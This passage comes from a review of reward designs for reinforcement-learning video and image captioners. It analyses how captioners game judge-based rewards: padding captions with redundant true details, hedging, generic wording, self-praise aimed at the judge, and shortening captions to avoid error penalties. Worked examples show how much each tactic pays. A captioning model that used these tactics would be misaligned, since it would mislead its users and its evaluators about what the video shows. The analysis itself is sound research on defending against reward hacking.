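The published numbers suggest that the timing safeguard may be weak. A 4.2-second scene inside a 14.2-second reference scene has an IoU of 0.30, yet Qwen3-Omni, whose scenes average 4.2 seconds, has an average IoU of 0.64. According to the main text, timing is scored after the merging step, which would explain the high figure. In that case, tiny scenes would not lower the timing scores much either. The agreement with human judges was measured on ordinary captions, so it doesn't show whether the safeguard works against tiny scenes. Yao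 and colleagues did not train a model on SodaM alone, so it is unknown whether such a model would learn to split scenes into tiny ones.

### CuRe: checking claims against the video

*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes CuRe, a reward that penalizes false statements. CuRe splits both the caption and the reference into claims. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, checks each of the caption's claims against the video and then matches the supported ones with the reference's claims.

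Let $C$ be the number of claims in the caption, $S$ the number that the video supports, $M$ the number that also match a reference claim, and $C^*$ the number of reference claims. Plain precision would be $S/C$ and plain recall $M/C^*$. CuRe changes both so that a true detail missing from the reference earns half credit:

$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S-M)}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\,u}{C^* + 0.5\,u}, \qquad u = \min(S-M,\; C^*-M).$$

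The reward is $0.7p + 0.3r$, minus a length penalty. The calculation runs separately for ten kinds of claim. Actions get the largest weight, 1.8, because they are what captions most often describe in too little detail.

Gao and colleagues added the limit in $u$ in response to gaming they observed, though they give no figures for how often it happened. Without the limit, the captioner could exploit recall by adding correct but redundant details that the reference did not mention. For example, suppose the reference has ten claims and the caption has twelve, of which nine are true and six match. The model then adds ten true but unimportant details.

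| | Original caption | With ten details added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| Recall without the limit | 0.652 | 0.758 |
| Recall with the limit | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| Length penalty | 0 | 0.14 |
| Final reward | 0.633 | 0.458 |

The length penalty starts when the caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference and reaches its maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times. Without the limit or the penalty, the padded caption would score 0.625, almost as much as the original.

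Gao and colleagues compared rewards on two other tests. DREAM-1K extracts events from the caption and a reference, then calculates precision and recall. In VCapsBench, a language model tries to answer questions about the video from the caption alone. The table shows how many questions it answered and what share of those answers were wrong. All the GRPO models started from the same model trained with cross-entropy.

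| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench answered | VCapsBench wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 77.5 | 16.8 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Plain precision and recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.6 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 77.8 | 15.1 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 16.3 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 78.6 | 13.8 |

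The full reward made the captions more accurate on both tests, but they covered fewer of the reference events on DREAM-1K. This is a natural result of giving precision 70% of the weight, because leaving out a doubtful claim is often safer than including it.

Oddly, the full reward produced higher precision than training on precision alone. The length penalty may partly explain this, because Gao and colleagues list it only in their definition of the full reward. Each row also comes from a single training run. Gao and colleagues report no human ratings, so the evidence for CuRe comes from tests that language models score.

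### MVRCap: questions in place of claims

A reward can also measure whether a caption answers questions about the video. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces MVRCap, a system that uses this kind of reward. MVRCap has 205,000 generated question-answer pairs for 5,000 videos, about 41 per video. The questions fall into six groups, including actions, camera work and the order of events. Some ask for basic facts, and others ask for fine details or the reasons behind an action.

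A language model that can't see the video answers the questions from the caption. With $a_d$ for the number of correct answers in group $d$, $n_d$ for the number of questions in it, and $l$ for the caption's length in tokens, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{a_d}{n_d} + R_{\text{fact}} + \max\!\Big(-1,\ \min\!\Big(0,\ \frac{1024-l}{256}\Big)\Big).$$

The judge grades factuality, $R_{\text{fact}}$, and lowers the grade when the caption invents objects, contradicts the reference's account of an action or puts events in the wrong order. Because the judge compares the caption with a reference caption rather than the video, it could miss an invented detail about something the reference doesn't mention. Similarly, a true detail could fail the text-only entailment check in CIDEnt.

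The last term, the conciseness constraint, is zero up to 1,024 tokens, so it does not discourage padding below that length. Each token beyond 1,024 lowers the reward by about 0.004, and the term reaches −1 at 1,280. One more correct answer raises the reward by about 0.024, enough to offset roughly six extra tokens.

The researchers removed one term at a time and measured the results on two benchmarks, VDC and the video part of CAPability.

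| Reward terms | VDC accuracy | CAPability, video F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| Factuality and conciseness | 47.1 | 33.8 |
| Coverage and conciseness | 47.9 | 34.1 |
| Coverage and factuality | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| All three | 49.7 | 37.3 |

Every reward term helped, and conciseness helped least. The comparison gives neither caption lengths nor counts of invented details, so it doesn't show whether the terms stopped the behaviour they target. A blind human evaluation reportedly favoured MVRCap too, but the main text gives no figures for it.

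### VCap: a partial reference and a visual check

The reward in *VCap* treats the reference caption as a witness that has seen only part of the scene. A judge model compares the reference with the new caption, then checks each apparent omission or contradiction against the image or video. If the picture contradicts the reference, the picture wins. The judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality:

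$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{correct}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{complete}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}.$$

For video, the reward replaces the text-quality score with a score for how well the caption divides the video into segments. It then adds 0.1 times another score, which covers one randomly chosen segment and includes text quality.

The authors use a simplified probability model to argue that a weak reference can still train a strong captioner. Suppose a scene has 20 facts, the reference mentions five at random, and the caption makes three mistakes about different facts. The reference exposes a mistake only if it mentions the same fact, so the chance that all three escape is

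$$\frac{15}{20}\times\frac{14}{19}\times\frac{13}{18} = 0.40.$$

With ten facts in the reference, the chance falls to 0.11. In this model, fewer mistakes are always safer, so the best caption has none, whatever the size of the reference. But real references tend to mention obvious facts rather than a random selection, so a captioner could learn that mistakes about minor details usually go unnoticed.

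The training results partly support the argument. Training raised the captioner, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, from an average of 77.9 to 81.5 on the image benchmark CapMAS, even though the initial references came from the same model before training. The average was 81.0 when the judge had only the reference and 77.7 when it had only the image, so most of the gain came from comparing the caption with the reference.

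On video, VCap also provides the clearest modern counterpart of fluent captions that describe the wrong event. These are its VCapsBench results.

| Training | Questions answered | Answered correctly | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 71.7% | 63.3% | 11.8% |
| VCap reward | 83.0% | 71.3% | 14.0% |
| VCap reward without correctness | 79.7% | 69.1% | 13.2% |
| VCap reward without completeness | 79.0% | 69.4% | 12.2% |

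The paper attributes the higher error rate to the larger number of claims, each of which could be wrong. But the published rates divide wrong answers by the number of questions answered, so a larger number of equally reliable claims would not raise them. After training, captions answered an additional 11.2% of the questions, and wrong answers account for 3.2 of those percentage points, more than a quarter of the net increase. Removing the correctness score did not increase the error rate.

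The human evaluation of VCap covered only images. For 500 images, the judge model listed possible omissions and errors in captions from five systems, and human annotators confirmed or rejected them. VCap had the fewest confirmed omissions (4,137) and the second-fewest confirmed errors (494), but its captions averaged 1,511 words, while those of the other systems averaged 351 to 497. The study did not measure whether readers would want captions that long. It also left out VCap's starting model, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

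The VCap reward agreed with the human ranking of two captions 61.1% of the time. The paper compares this with a chance level of 50%, but it counts ties as agreement, so the true chance level is somewhat higher.

### Captions that say less

Coverage rewards encourage a model to say too much, but a judge that gives one score to the whole caption can encourage it to say too little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) measures this effect in long image captions by training the same model on 10,000 images with several different rewards. For two of these rewards, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with a reference caption in one version and without it in the other.

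Both versions quickly earned high rewards while their captions became much shorter. On 160 test images with human-written references, invented details became rarer but missing facts became more common, especially when the judge had no reference. A judge can easily detect a false claim, but it needs information about what the caption should have included to detect an omission. Without that information, leaving out anything doubtful is an effective way to raise the score. Gemini also counted the errors in this test, so the finding does not rest on human ratings.

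Their alternative has the judge list the differences between the caption and a reference, check each against the image and rate the severity of any error. In one version, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{total severity of the caption's errors}}{\text{maximum severity} \times \text{number of differences}}.$$

A vague caption might produce no differences, so the researchers give such captions a neutral reward instead of a perfect one. They describe hedging and repetition as common forms of reward hacking and instruct the judge to count both as errors. Another penalty shrinks the reward exponentially when the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" exceeds a limit that depends on the caption's length.

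This reward kept captions longer and reduced invented details without a large increase in omissions. Padding can still raise the reward, however. A caption with three errors of maximum severity among ten differences receives 0.70. If it adds ten correct details that the judge lists as further differences, the reward rises to 0.85, although the three errors remain.

*BalCapRL* (2026) found the same tendency towards short captions. Training without the reward's length term made captions shorter than those of the starting model. One caption score fell, but two others rose slightly, so those two would not have revealed the problem. Setting a minimum length of half the reference's largely solved it, while setting a maximum length did not help.

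### Truncation, repetition and generic wording

None of these studies counts captions that break off mid-sentence, so they don't show whether the old truncation problem persists. TimeChat-Captioner gives no format reward to a description that stops before the end of its list, because the output can't be read as a list. Fragments lost credit in a similar way once the scorer counted the end token. But a sentence can still break off inside a correctly formatted list. Incomplete captions now more often omit facts, a problem that *ClaimDiff-RL* and *BalCapRL* both observed.

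The redundant details that Gao and colleagues observed resemble the earlier problem of repetition. Yao and colleagues say they use a length reward partly to prevent repetitive output that never ends. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *CapRL++* that judge models can reward either wordiness or brevity, depending on the judge's biases. Their own reward uses multiple-choice questions, which they consider hard to game, but they still include a length term to stop the model from lengthening captions to cover more answers. The term starts to fall after 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072, so it has no effect until a caption is very long.

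VCap instead discourages repetition through its text-quality score and through a sampling setting that lowers the probability of words the caption has already used. The text-quality instructions also tell the judge to penalize self-praise, such as a closing claim that the caption has described every element. A judge model might score a caption higher because of such a claim, whereas n-gram metrics would have given it no credit. The paper does not report how often the captioner wrote such claims. Text quality is worth up to 0.1 out of 1 in the image reward. In the video reward, it counts only through the single segment, where it is worth up to 0.01, so self-praise lowers that reward very little.

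A reward for specific claims discourages generic wording, because a caption that fits every video covers few of those claims. *MVRCap* uses detailed questions partly to prevent generic captions from earning high rewards. Hedging, which *ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes, is the closest modern counterpart to generic wording, since "a red or brown vehicle" is harder to prove wrong than "a red car". But none of the studies repeats the older test of whether a search model can find the right image or video from its caption. Better question answering suggests that captions contain more specific information, but it doesn't show that their wording has become more varied.

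### How reliable the judges are

All of these rewards rely on a model's ability to tell a better caption from a worse one. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, using pairs of video captions. For each pair, a model wrote a draft, trained experts pointed out its mistakes, and a model revised the draft until the experts found it accurate. A judge succeeded if it scored the corrected caption higher than the draft, which random guessing would do half the time.

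| Judge | Preferred the corrected caption |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the experts' corrections | 89.8% |

The untrained Qwen models usually preferred the caption with the mistakes. Using their judgments as a reward would push a captioner towards the errors that the experts had removed.

The results don't transfer directly to claim-level rewards, because Cen and colleagues had models judge whole captions, while CuRe's judge checks short claims one at a time, which should be easier. That judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is also much larger than the Qwen3-VL models in the table. Still, the low scores fit the finding in *VCap* that training worked almost as well when the judge had no image, but failed when it had no reference. Current judges seem better at comparing two texts than at checking a text against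 a picture or video. If so, the mistakes most likely to remain after training are about details the reference doesn't mention.
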